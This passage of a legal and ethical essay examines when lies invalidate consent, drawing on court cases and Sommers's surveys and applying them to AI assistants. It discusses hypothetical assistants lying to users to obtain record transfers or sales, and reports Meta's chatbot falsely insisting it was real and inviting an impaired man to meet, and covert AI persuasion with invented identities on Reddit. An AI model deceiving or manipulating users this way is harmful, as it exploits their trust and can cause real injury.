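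A jury awarded Food Lion $1,402 in compensation and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive award excessive, and it was reduced to $315,000. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999) left Food Lion with $2.

The appeal judges followed Posner on the lies in the applications. They found no case in which a false résumé had made a successful applicant a trespasser as soon as she arrived for work. They also thought such a rule would not protect the ownership and peaceful possession of land.

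But the reporters did trespass when they filmed in the non-public parts of the stores. Food Lion had let them into those areas to do their jobs. By filming there for another employer that aimed to expose Food Lion, they broke an employee's duty of loyalty and went beyond what they had permission to do. The judges compared this with a North Carolina case in which a woman had a private detective hide a camera in the ceiling of her estranged husband's bedroom. Even if she had permission to enter his house, a jury could find that the permission did not cover installing the camera.

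So the lies Dale and Barnett told to get inside did not invalidate Food Lion's consent, but that consent did not cover everything they did there. This distinction is useful for AI agents. Suppose someone gives an agent access to her email because of a false claim about its security record, and the agent then reads her messages to build an advertising profile. Even if the false claim does not invalidate her consent to the access, she never agreed to the profile.

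Food Lion also lost its fraud claim, which sought the reporters' wages and the cost of hiring and training them. Although the reporters soon left, the judges held that Food Lion could not reasonably have relied on their staying, because either side could end the employment at any time. The company had paid the wages because the reporters came in and did the work, which Dale did well enough for her supervisor to say that she would "make a good meat wrapper".

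Judge Niemeyer dissented on this point, arguing that any new employee might leave after a week, but there was no chance that these two would stay, and Food Lion spent money training them because it didn't know that. He seems right that Food Lion was deceived about something it cared about. The majority answered that the lost chance of keeping a meat wrapper, in a job with high turnover, was too speculative to measure in dollars.

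Other courts have been less tolerant of deceptive entry. In 1998 a New York court held that a reporter who posed as a patient, with false identification and insurance cards, could not rely on the medical office's consent. The testers in *Desnick* had used almost the same method. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005) described a Miami case in which the judge dismissed a fraud claim against an undercover television reporter but, relying partly on *Food Lion*, let the trespass claim go to trial.

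### Mistakes about the invasion

Section 892B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law, gives a general rule for these cases. Consent is ineffective if the person was substantially mistaken about the nature of the invasion of her interests (the contact, entry or other intrusion she is agreeing to) or about how much harm to expect from it. The other party must have known about the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation.

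The Fourth Circuit cited this section as if it conflicted with Posner's decision. But the judges left out the words about the nature of the invasion and the extent of the harm, which makes the rule look much broader than it is. The full rule is consistent with both the eye clinic case and the birth case. The clinic's doctors knew they were letting strangers in for eye examinations, but were mistaken about why the strangers had come. Mrs. Roberts thought a medical man was attending her, when a layman was watching her give birth.

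One of the Restatement's illustrations closely resembles the English case of *Linekar*. A man gets a woman to agree to sex by promising her $100, then pays with a counterfeit bill, as he had always intended. He has not committed battery, because her mistake was about the money. By contrast, Posner notes that a man who conceals a venereal disease has committed battery.

The disease example shows how section 892B differs from the old distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement. A person with a concealed infection performs the same physical act as a person without one, but the partner's mistake is about harm, so it invalidates consent. Jason Lawrance's lie about his vasectomy would probably invalidate consent too, because it deceived the woman about her risk of pregnancy, whether or not sex with a fertile man is a different act from sex with an infertile one.

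Section 892B goes further than a rule against lying, because it also covers mistakes that the other party knows about but did nothing to cause. When consent fails under this section, it fails only for the invasion or harm that the person did not expect. A patient who agrees to an injection but is deceived about one of the drugs in it may still have consented to the needle.

### The wrong and the permission

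Before Posner heard the appeal, the trial judge in *Desnick v. Capital Cities* (1994) had also dismissed the trespass claim, saying that the clinic might have a remedy for fraud or misrepresentation but not for trespass. This approach is attractive because it lets us say that someone who lies about his reasons did something wrong, and perhaps punishable, without saying that he had no permission. The restaurant critic isn't a trespasser, and the fraudulent car buyer can be liable for fraud without being liable for trespassing in the showroom.

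It works less well if there is no other remedy. Dr. Desnick let a camera crew into his Chicago office because the producer had promised him a "fair and balanced" report with no undercover filming. The clinic sued for fraud over those promises and lost. Posner reasoned that Illinois law provides a remedy for false promises only if they are part of a larger scheme, that a successful businessman should have been sceptical of investigative journalists, and that nothing damaging in the broadcast came from the Chicago visit. Food Lion also lost its fraud claim.

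That may not trouble anyone who thinks the public needed to know about the eye operations and the meat. But the argument that a deceived person can always sue for something else holds only if the other lawsuit can succeed. It also doesn't refute Dougherty or Bromwich and Millum, who would say that the clinic's consent was morally invalid if the hidden cameras were a deal breaker. Judges have reasons for upholding consent that have little to do with morality, including the old boundaries between torts.

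### The paint supplier

The law can punish a lie severely without treating the agreement as if it had never existed, as happened in a case about painting supplies. The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) wanted to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Federal money paid for much of the work, so contractors had to give a share of the contract to a "disadvantaged business", a small company owned and controlled by socially and economically disadvantaged people. Stamatios Kousisis, a manager at Alpha Painting and Construction, told PennDOT that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from Markias, a company that qualified.

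Alpha really bought its supplies elsewhere. Its suppliers sent their bills to Markias, which added a few percent and passed them on to Kousisis. He then wrote one cheque for the supplies and another for the markup. Markias made about $170,000 for handling the paperwork. Alpha did the painting to PennDOT's satisfaction and made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

A jury convicted Alpha and Kousisis of wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and a judge sentenced Kousisis to nearly six years in prison. They appealed, arguing that PennDOT had received painting worth what it paid. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to get someone into a transaction can be guilty of fraud even if he did not intend the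 victim to lose money overall.

Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, began with the statute, which requires a scheme to "obtain" money or property. A collector who pays a fair price for a sculpture has still obtained it. Barrett then looked at how courts had historically treated fraud. A victim who wanted to cancel a contract usually didn't have to prove a financial loss, and neither did a prosecutor who charged someone with the crime of false pretences. Only a victim who sued for damages had to prove one, because damages are meant to make up for a loss.

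Her main example was an 1840 case from Maine. A man traded a horse for a colt and five dollars by falsely claiming that it was a particular horse called the Charley. He argued that his horse was just as good, but the court convicted him.

Alpha's lawyers tried to explain cases like this as an exception for buyers who receive something different from what the seller promised. Barrett answered that there is no principled way to apply the exception. The buyer in Maine got a horse, perhaps a sound one, but it wasn't the Charley. Whether he got what he agreed to buy depends on which description we use. Judges faced the same difficulty in the cases about condoms and vasectomies. Barrett thought courts should instead ask whether the lie was material.

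Justice Gorsuch agreed that Kousisis was guilty but worried about how far the ruling would reach. He imagined a babysitter who denies having a criminal record because she is ashamed of an old burglary conviction. The parents hire and pay her, and she does excellent work. Gorsuch feared that she could now face up to 20 years in prison, because her lie was deliberate, surely material, and got her the money. He would require proof that the victim did not receive what the defendant promised. PennDOT did not receive what it was promised, since it had paid for work that involved a disadvantaged supplier.

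It is hard to believe that the babysitter belongs in prison, but Gorsuch's test doesn't clearly protect her. If PennDOT bargained for "painting with a disadvantaged supplier", the parents could say they bargained for "a babysitter with no criminal record" and didn't get one.

Justice Sotomayor also wanted a narrower ruling. In her view, Alpha had promised one thing and delivered something materially different, and that was enough to decide the case. She would have left open what happens when someone delivers exactly what he promised but lies about something else. One of her examples is a used-car salesman who describes the car truthfully but falsely says another buyer is coming to see it later that day. Many sales chatbots could tell a similar lie by claiming that only two places are left.

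Kousisis's crime did not make the contract void. Barrett listed cancellation as an option PennDOT could have sought if it had discovered the scheme early, and a contract that never took effect could not be cancelled. Alpha's painters had permission to be on the bridge, even though the lie that won Alpha the contract was a federal crime.

### Three tests of materiality

If materiality separates harmless lies from criminal ones, its definition matters a great deal. The Supreme Court of the United States declined to define it because Kousisis and Alpha had not disputed that their lies were material. Two of the three possible definitions are familiar from contract law, the reasonable-person test and the particular-listener test. The third is stricter and counts a lie as material only if it concerns the essence of the bargain, meaning what the agreement was for.

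Courts have traditionally accepted a lie that meets either of the first two tests. Barrett's summary of the particular-listener test is a little broader than the contracts Restatement's because it also covers a speaker who should have known about the listener's special concern.

The prosecution argued for the essence test, even though the test would make its own cases harder to win. It was asking for a fraud law with no requirement of financial loss, and Justice Thomas's opinion suggests that it offered a strict test of materiality to assure the justices that prosecutors would be kept away from everyday lies.

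Thomas applied the government's own test and doubted that Alpha's lie met it. The contracts ran to more than a thousand pages, and he thought their purpose was to repair bridges. The supplier made no difference to the quality of the work. PennDOT had to deduct money for late or poor work, but it did not have to act if a contractor failed to use a disadvantaged business. He also suggested that the requirement to use one was unlikely to be essential, since contractors flouted it so widely and it might be unconstitutional.

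He borrowed an example from an earlier case about government health contracts. If the government buys medical services and also requires the contractor to use American-made staplers, a contractor who uses foreign ones without saying so has not necessarily hidden anything material.

Sotomayor applied the essence test to the same contracts and reached the opposite result. Of the 17 warranties in the signed documents, only this one came with an express statement that breaking it was a material breach that could end the contract. PennDOT had devoted a whole phase of the bidding to it. The federal grants also depended on it, so PennDOT could not have funded the projects as it did without it.

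I think Sotomayor has the stronger argument if "essence" means what PennDOT could not do without, but Thomas does if it means the physical work the painters were there to do. The essence test therefore has the same weakness as the distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement, because both require us to decide what an agreement is really about.

The reasonable-person test avoids that problem but covers a lot of ordinary lying, including the babysitter's. It also leaves out unusual people, such as the racehorse buyer whose grandfather founded the stable.

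The particular-listener test protects that buyer, and it is especially relevant to AI. A salesman who meets a customer once knows little about her, but an assistant that has talked with her every day for a year may have evidence that she distrusts new companies, or that she will pay for anything her late husband would have liked. The more information a persuader has about someone, the more of its false statements will be material under this test. If a developer designed the assistant to remember these things, Barrett's "should have known" makes it a weak excuse that nobody at the company knew them.

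### Cancelling an agreement after someone else's lie

Contract law uses both essentiality and materiality, but for different purposes. Section 163 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, quoted in LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, treats lies about the "character or essential terms" of a contract much as the commercial code treats a note that someone signs thinking it is a receipt. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* reports that most authorities treat such a contract as void, though a few have suggested that it is only voidable and that the victim must act promptly.

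Lies about anything else fall under section 164, which can make the contract voidable. As with the racehorse's time, an honest misstatement is enough if it is material, so a customer misled by a company's chatbot can cancel without proving intent to deceive. This makes section 164 easier to use than the law of fraud, since a chatbot's intent may be impossible to prove.

Cancelling a contract usually means that both sides give back what they received, which is sometimes impossible. The Fourth Circuit noted that Food Lion could not undo its employment contracts because it could not return the work the reporters had done wrapping meat and staffing the deli counter. Private information can't be fully returned either, because employees who have read a file still know what was in it after the company deletes it.

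Sometimes the person who lies is not the one who benefits. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* gives the traditional rule that a victim can't cancel a deal because of an outsider's lie. There is an exception if the liar was, or claimed to be, an agent of the party who benefited, even if that party was innocent at the outset and never authorised the lie. Page adds that a party who knowingly takes advantage of a lie can also lose the deal, even if the liar was not his agent.

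Section 164 gives more protection to people deceived by someone outside the contract. They can cancel unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and has already given something of value or relied significantly on the deal.

If a company's sales chatbot lies to a customer who then signs up, the company would probably hurt its own case by arguing that software is not a person and so can't be its agent. The chatbot's statements would then be the company's own, much like a false claim in a brochure. The company would also have trouble claiming to be an innocent outsider, because it chose the chatbot, put it in front of customers and kept the proceeds.

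A business that only receives customers from someone else's chatbot has a stronger case. But it loses that protection if it had reason to know how the chatbot was persuading them, for example because dozens of new customers mentioned the same false discount.

### Ana's doctor and the year the clinic opened

In the second version of the records example, the assistant falsely tells Ana that her doctor has asked for the transfer. This is not fraud in the factum under any natural description of the transfer, because she knows what is being sent and who will get it.

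The lie is material under the traditional tests. A reasonable patient would give a lot of weight to her doctor's request, and an assistant that mentions the request to persuade her has reason to know that. The result under the essence test is less clear. One could say that she agreed to a transfer of records, which took place, or that she agreed to carry out her doctor's request, when there was no such request.

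As far as contract law applies, then, Ana's agreement is at least voidable. It is harder to say whether the clinic had permission to read the records before she cancelled. Under section 892B, the question is whether she was mistaken about the nature of the intrusion or the harm to expect from it. If the clinic is going to treat her, she has made no such mistake, and the clinic is like the restaurant critic, a real customer with a hidden reason for coming.

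But suppose the clinic has no part in Ana's care and wants the records so it can find people to sell treatments to. Most people don't want strangers reading their medical history unless those strangers are helping to care for them, and the false request made it seem that the clinic was. This makes the clinic more like the false meter reader, or Scattergood at the birth, and Ana's consent probably fails even though the file went to the right address.

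The wire fraud statute under which Kousisis was convicted may not help Ana. It covers only schemes to get the victim's money or property, and Ana lost privacy. If the clinic paid the assistant's company for her records, that money came from the clinic, not from her. So even if we decide that her permission stands and the lie was a separate wrong, we can't assume that the lie is punishable as fraud.

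In the third version, the only false statement is the year the clinic opened. A reasonable patient wouldn't care whether it was 2011 or 2012, and the date has nothing to do with the essence of what she agreed to, so her consent is valid. Even if the assistant misstated the year deliberately, she couldn't cancel under contract law, because the date didn't contribute substantially to her decision.

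The lie would matter if Ana had told the assistant a month ago that a newly opened clinic once misdiagnosed her sister, and that she would never trust a new clinic again. Suppose this clinic opened last spring, and the assistant says it opened in 1998. The date is now material to Ana, and the assistant had enough information to know that. An auditor who checked the assistant's statements without reading the earlier conversation could easily dismiss the false date as trivial.

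## Experiments on which lies people think cancel consent

Rubenfeld and Dougherty draw opposite lessons from sex obtained by lying, but both assume that most people don't think of it as rape. Sommers tested assumptions like this one in a series of online surveys of American adults that covered much more than sex. In each of her stories, one person has a deal breaker, and another person who knows about it deliberately lies to get their consent, rather than just exaggerating or keeping quiet. She wrote the stories so that almost any theorist of consent would call the consent invalid.

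### Married men, surgeons and termites

In the first story, Ellen makes it clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank is married but tells her he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. A hundred people moved a slider between 0 ("not at all") and 100 ("very much") to show whether Ellen had consented. The average answer was 77. About a third chose 100, and only four chose 0, presumably the answer Dougherty would give.

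Participants still judged Frank harshly, rating his behaviour 85 for wrongness and Frank himself 13 for likeability on similar scales. The results hardly changed when Sommers swapped the sexes, so that Ellen lied to Frank.

Other groups, mostly of about 50 people, read stories about other lies:

| What the person agreed to | The lie | Average rating of consent (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | He is straight (he is bisexual) | 90 |
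| Sex | He has no criminal record | 62 |
| Sex | He does not have HIV (she catches it) | 49 |
| Ankle surgery | The patient's insurance will pay | 67 |
| A police search of a flat | The officers want drugs (they want guns) | 82 |
| A brain scan for research | The study is about Alzheimer's disease | 73 |
| Buying a house | The house has no termites | 73 |

Sommers then gave five of the stories, one for each kind of agreement, to a nationally representative sample. Their ratings did not differ significantly between sex, surgery, searches, research and contracts. This is a problem for Rubenfeld's riddle, because ordinary people don't seem to believe that deception generally invalidates consent, in sex or anywhere else.

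Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest, especially about HIV. About half thought the encounter in that story was non-consensual, and 60 percent said it was not rape. One suggested it was attempted murder instead. Whether the woman caught the virus made no significant difference to the answers. In another pair of stories, police lied to get into a man's flat, and it mattered little whether they found child pornography or a bootleg recording of a Broadway musical. If people were choosing their answers to justify the outcome they wanted, these details should have changed what they said.

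### Whether people mean valid consent

Sommers ran two sets of experiments to rule out the possibility that participants meant only that Ellen had said yes. Saying yes is factual consent, which no philosopher would deny she gave.

The first set of experiments compared consent obtained by lying with a refusal. In the scenario, Sophia is about to have surgery on her left ankle, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her right foot during the same operation. She will agree only if her insurance covers it, which it doesn't. In one version, the surgeon tells her the truth and she refuses, but he fixes the bunion anyway while she is unconscious. In the other, he lies about the coverage, she agrees, and he fixes it.

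The 101 participants rated Sophia's consent at 8 on average when she had refused and 42 when the surgeon had lied. They also thought he deserved less punishment for the operation itself if he had lied (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if she had refused (6.2). A pair of stories about sex showed the same pattern. Emily tells her boyfriend that he may wake her with sex only if he has been tested for Zika, a virus that can spread through sex. He hasn't been tested but does it anyway. Participants were much less inclined to call this rape if he had lied to get her agreement (2.2 out of 7) than if he had admitted the truth and she had said no (4.5).

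So most people give some weight to consent obtained by a lie. But 42 is below the middle of the scale, and 60 percent of those who read about the surgeon's lie said that as jurors they would find he had committed battery. Sommers writes that "large majorities" think victims of fraud give valid consent, which is too strong for Sophia's case. Her participants seem to have thought that the lie weakened Sophia's consent but did not cancel it.

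The second set compared lies with threats. Kevin wants to sleep with Ann, who refuses to sleep with married men. He either lies about being married or threatens to spread an embarrassing secret she once told him. Ann says yes both times, so anyone rating factual consent should have given both stories a high score. The 111 participants rated her consent at an average of 75.7 after the lie and 31.4 after the blackmail. An earlier group had rated the two tactics as almost equally wrong, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a belief that blackmail is worse. One participant wrote that the deceived Ann "still had a choice, which she made".

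A further experiment, with 151 people, added a version in which Kevin gets Ann so drunk that she can hardly stand. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Ann's consent at 5.5 on average after the lie, 3.9 after the drinks and 3.2 after the blackmail.

This is good evidence that most participants were judging whether the yes was valid, though not with complete consistency. When Sommers asked whether the blackmailed Ann had given Kevin "permission", the average rose to 57. Philosophers treat valid consent and permission as nearly the same thing, but some participants evidently did not.

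Later work suggests one reason why people treat lies so leniently. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that ordinary judgements of valid consent depend on whether a person has the capacity to make autonomous decisions, not on whether she uses it in the case at hand. A sober woman who believes a lie still has that capacity, while a very drunk one may not. This doesn't explain why people think blackmail invalidates consent, since a blackmailed person can still think clearly. People probably also require that she was free to refuse.

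### The twin in the bed

Some participants blamed the victims. One thought the patient in the ankle story should have called his insurance company himself. But Ann would be just as easy to blame for telling Kevin her secret or accepting his drinks, and people still said she hadn't consented in those stories.

Another possible explanation is that a deceived person wants what she agrees to, at least at the time, while a blackmailed person doesn't. Sommers tested this with three stories, each read by about a third of 152 participants. In one, Alexandra spends the night with Mike. In the morning he goes out for coffee, and his identical twin, Barry, gets into bed and pretends to be him. Barry asks if she wants to have sex, and she says yes. In the other two, there is no twin, and Barry is the man she has been dating. He has lied to her about having HIV in one story and about being married in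 the other.

The average consent rating was 25.9 for the story about the twin, 45.6 for the one about hidden HIV and 78.6 for the one about the hidden marriage. Ratings of whether the sex was rape followed the opposite order, at 73, 34 and 5. Alexandra wanted to have sex in all three stories, so most people can't think that wanting sex is what makes consent valid.

The twin result agrees with the Canadian judges who decided a real case about an identical twin, but it doesn't settle why the lie matters so much, because two explanations predict the same result. People may care more about who they are sleeping with than about anything else, which would make the lie extremely material. Or the partner's identity may be part of what the act is, which would make the lie essential.

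### Brett's abdomen and Brett's ears

To separate the two explanations, Sommers needed lies that were essential but not very material, and lies that were material but not essential. In her fifth study, 604 people each read one of six stories. The stories used three settings, with two lies for each.

In the medical setting, Brett volunteers to sit still while a professor examines him in front of a class of medical students. He does this because he wants to make a difference, and he always chooses the activities with the most impact.

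In one version, the professor tells Brett that the exam will teach the students something new, but they have already covered the material, so Brett's morning is wasted. This lie defeats his whole reason for volunteering, but the professor does examine him as he agreed.

In the other version, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen and then examines his ears instead. Brett has no particular reason to prefer one exam to the other, but the exam he gets is different from the one the professor described.

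Participants rated how much they agreed that "there was consent in this situation" and guessed how much the fact in question mattered to Brett. They thought the usefulness of the exam mattered more to him than the body part, yet they saw more consent when the professor had lied about the exam's usefulness than about the body part.

The other two settings gave the same result. One was a story about a tattoo artist and his client, Amber. In one version, he promises her the Japanese word for "wisdom" and gives her the Chinese one. In the other, he misleads her about which tattoos will offend many of her own clients, whose religion has rules about tattoos. The third setting was a shop. Across all three settings, the kind of lie accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in people's judgements of consent, which is a fairly large effect for a change of a few sentences.

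Sommers concludes that judgements of consent depend on how essential a lie is, not on how much it matters to the person deceived. Her participants therefore roughly agree with the old distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement, which legal scholars have attacked for decades. But each pair of lies differed in both respects, so the study supports only the narrower conclusion that essentiality outweighs materiality when the two conflict. Materiality may still have some effect. In the earlier studies, people saw much less consent after a lie about HIV than after a lie about marriage, though neither lie was about who the partner was or which physical act would take place, so the danger seems to have affected their judgements.

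Participants may also have been answering a simpler question about Brett, which is whether his yes covered what happened, rather than ranking lies. They may then have given only a little weight to how dishonestly the professor got that yes. Suppose the professor had honestly planned to examine Brett's abdomen and changed his mind on stage. Brett still wouldn't have agreed to have his ears examined, because nobody had asked him about them. He would be in the same position as the patient whose surgeon operates on the wrong knee because of a mix-up.

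### Measuring what is essential

A sceptic could object that this explanation is circular. It assumes that the body part is essential to a medical exam and that the exam's usefulness is not. If the evidence for this is that people think a lie about the body part undermines consent, then "essential" only means "the sort of thing that undermines consent", and the word can't explain why people judge the two lies differently. Westen makes a similar complaint about judges.

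Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for a measure of essence that doesn't mention consent. She borrowed two linguistic tests from cognitive scientists who study how people mentally divide up actions. The first relies on how the word "by" orders descriptions of an action. For example, we say that a man turned on the light by flipping the switch, but not that he flipped the switch by turning on the light. People can judge such sentences without any opinion about whether someone consented, so their judgments can serve as independent evidence of how they picture the action. The second test concerns what someone is "basically doing."

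The "by" test predicted people's judgements of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not. The first result answers the charge of circularity, because it is much harder to fit an answer about grammar to a preferred verdict than an answer about what is essential. But if people had a single clear idea of an action's essence, both tests should have detected it. Either the second test is a poor measure, or the "by" test detects something more specific than essence. Even a perfect test would only show how people divide up actions, and someone could still ask why the victim of a lie should be bound by that division.

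### Language models as survey participants

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated part of the fifth study with language models in place of people, using the shop story. Steve needs to spend a little more at a store to earn a free trip to Europe, so he orders a $50 toy, which he plans to give to charity. He cares about the trip and hardly at all about the toy. A salesperson lies to him about either what the toy is (a bicycle or a camera) or whether the purchase counts towards the trip.

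A model shown both versions side by side may infer what the researcher is looking for and adjust its answers. To avoid this, Arbel randomly assigned one of the lies to each new session. He treated each session as a separate participant, because a model reached through a programming interface retains nothing from earlier sessions. He also wrote 202 personas for the models to play, with details such as age, politics and religion. Each of eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, gave ratings as each persona and again without one, for a total of 3,232 judgements.

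Seven of the eight models reproduced both effects when they used the personas. They thought the lie about the trip mattered more to Steve, and they also saw more consent after it. These are the averages on a seven-point scale, with Arbel's figures for Sommers's human participants:

| | Lie about the trip | Lie about the toy |
|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered, people | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| How much it mattered, models | 6.4 | 5.0 |
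| Consent, people | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Consent, models | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The models ranked the two lies in the same order as people did, but they rated consent far lower after both, and the gap between the lies was only about a third as large. Arbel speculates that safety training may have made the models cautious about consent. He concludes more generally that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat each reproduced the pattern only with personas or only without them, so the result also depends on how the models are prompted.

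It is hard to know whether the models inferred the pattern or had seen it in their training data. Arbel wanted stories that were unlikely to be in that data, but Sommers had published the shop story, along with her results, in 2020. Random assignment stops a model from comparing two sessions, but the article could still have been in its training data. Arbel admits that he can't completely rule this out. He also reports that seven successes out of eight would be unlikely by chance, but that calculation treats the models as independent, even though they were trained on much of the same text. Testing a new story with the same structure would be more useful than testing more models.

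### What a model might learn from ordinary people

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A model trained on the approval of ordinary people might therefore learn to treat consent as intact after a persuasive lie. None of the experiments above tested this hypothesis.

Suppose a rater who thinks like Sommers's participants reads the second version of the records example, in which the assistant falsely tells Ana that her doctor asked for her records. He marks the assistant down for the lie but not for sending the records without permission, because he thinks Ana gave it. After many ratings like this, the model might learn to treat such a lie as a minor fault that leaves the user's consent valid.

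The difference would show up after someone discovered the lie. Suppose the assistant learns, before the transfer finishes, that Ana's doctor never made the request. A model that thought her consent was invalid would stop and ask her again, while one with the ordinary view might apologise for the mistake and keep sending the file.

There are good reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Participants strongly disapproved of the liars even when they thought the consent was valid, so raters who notice a lie will probably penalise it. Raters who don't notice may reward it, but not because of their views about consent. And if training on approval gave models the ordinary view, Arbel's models should have found about as much consent as people did, but they found much less.

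On the other hand, the models kept the ordinary ranking, in which a lie about the act undermines consent more than a lie that matters more to the victim. A model's ratings of a story about a shop are also weak evidence of what it does with a user's records. A direct test would give a model tasks in which it discovers midway that the user's consent depended on a falsehood. The falsehood would concern the act in half the tasks and a reason for agreeing in the other half, with equal harm at stake. If the model stopped to ask again only when the falsehood concerned the act, the hypothesis would be much more plausible.

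### Whether ordinary judgement should set the standard

If most people think Ellen consented, perhaps the law should agree with them. Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld, two legal scholars Sommers discusses, argue that criminal law should follow the community's sense of justice. They think citizens should be able to see their own norms in the law, and that people are less willing to obey rules they find unreasonable. Robinson doesn't require everyone to agree on the right punishment, as long as they agree on which offences are worse. Sommers's participants nearly meet that condition, since on average they ranked blackmail and drugging with alcohol as worse than lies, and lies about the act as worse than other lies.

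Fairness to defendants is another consideration. In an Iowa case, Carl Ramsey asked a truck driver for a lift to a party three miles away. There was no party, and Ramsey planned to attack the driver and steal his vehicle. The state's kidnapping law applied to moving a person without his consent and did not mention deception. The Iowa Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether Ramsey had used force or "artful deception". Ramsey obviously knew he was committing a crime, but few people would have guessed the crime was kidnapping, since the driver had willingly driven himself.

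Sommers nevertheless rejects the ordinary view as a standard for law. Majorities can be wrong, and between an eighth and a half of the participants in her surveys disagreed with the majority. She mainly objects that the ordinary view defeats the purpose of consent, which is to let people decide for their own reasons. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion for a reason most people don't share. The ordinary view seems to have a fixed list of features that matter, such as the body part (in Brett's case, his ears) and the partner's identity. It gives much less protection to reasons that aren't on the list, such as Brett's wish to do something useful.

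This objection is even stronger when an assistant knows its user well enough to choose a lie about something that matters to her but to few others. A standard that ignores personal reasons would give her the least protection against the lies that are especially effective on her.

The ordinary view can also discourage victims from complaining. One participant volunteered that a doctor had once lied to him about whether his insurance would cover a procedure. He was angry and thought he might have grounds to sue, but he felt he had still consented "of my own free will". If users of an AI product think the same way, a company that counts complaints will underestimate how often its assistant deceives people into agreeing.

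Arbel proposes a more modest role for ordinary judgement. Judges would consult simulated people much as they consult a dictionary, and if they departed from the ordinary view they would have to say so and defend their choice. That seems reasonable for questions about what someone agreed to. Whether "save a private copy" covers sending a file to a clinic depends on how ordinary people use those words, which a good survey could help to establish. But whether a liar is entitled to keep what he got by lying is a moral question that a survey can't settle, and the people who answered Sommers's surveys may have got it wrong.

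Lawmakers who depart from the ordinary view of consent need to say so plainly, because jurors will otherwise apply that view. The criminal codes of 21 American states don't define consent. Arizona's code says there is no consent if someone intentionally deceives the victim about "the nature of the act", but Sommers expects many jurors to decide that a man who hides his HIV has not deceived his partner about that, because the act was still sex. Iowa's law on false imprisonment is clearer because it explicitly covers restricting another person's movement by "force, threat, or deception".

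## Chatbots that passed as human: Meta's "Big sis Billie" and the Reddit experiment

Sommers's participants saw little consent when Alexandra slept with a man she mistook for his twin. Alexandra was wrong about which person she was with, but in two cases that came to light in 2025, people exchanged messages with a chatbot that they thought was a human being.

### "I'm REAL"

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot on Facebook Messenger that he believed was a woman. Facebook's owner, Meta, had created the character. Horwitz (2025) reported the story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the chat transcript.

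Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained his mental focus. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. His first message to the chatbot was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot started flirting. At first he called it his sister and said it should visit him. He also told it about his stroke and said he was confused.

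The chatbot wrote that it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". He replied that they should meet first. When it offered to come to New Jersey, he suggested visiting it instead. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off for the station after dark, at a jog, and fell near a university parking lot about two miles away, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support. His family found the messages when they looked through his phone the day after the fall.

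A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the character's picture.

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Horwitz found nothing in the rules to stop a chatbot from telling users that it was a real person or from proposing to meet them. The rules said chatbots could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. After Reuters asked about that provision, Meta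 removed it and said it was revising the document. At the time of the report, Meta had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give adults false information or engage in romantic role play with them. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

Meta declined to comment on the man's death or on why it lets chatbots tell users they are real. The case became known because he died, but his death doesn't determine whether the lie invalidated anyone's consent. He could have fallen in the same place on his way to see a real friend, and he would have been deceived just as badly if he had reached New York safely and found nobody there.

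### Arguing with strangers on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. The first drew only on the post itself. For the second, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In each case the software drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

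The personalised replies won deltas 18 percent of the time and the ones based on the post alone 17 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments. But some of the accounts also used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The abstract doesn't give separate results for the replies that used these identities, so some of the success may have come from false life stories rather than good arguments.

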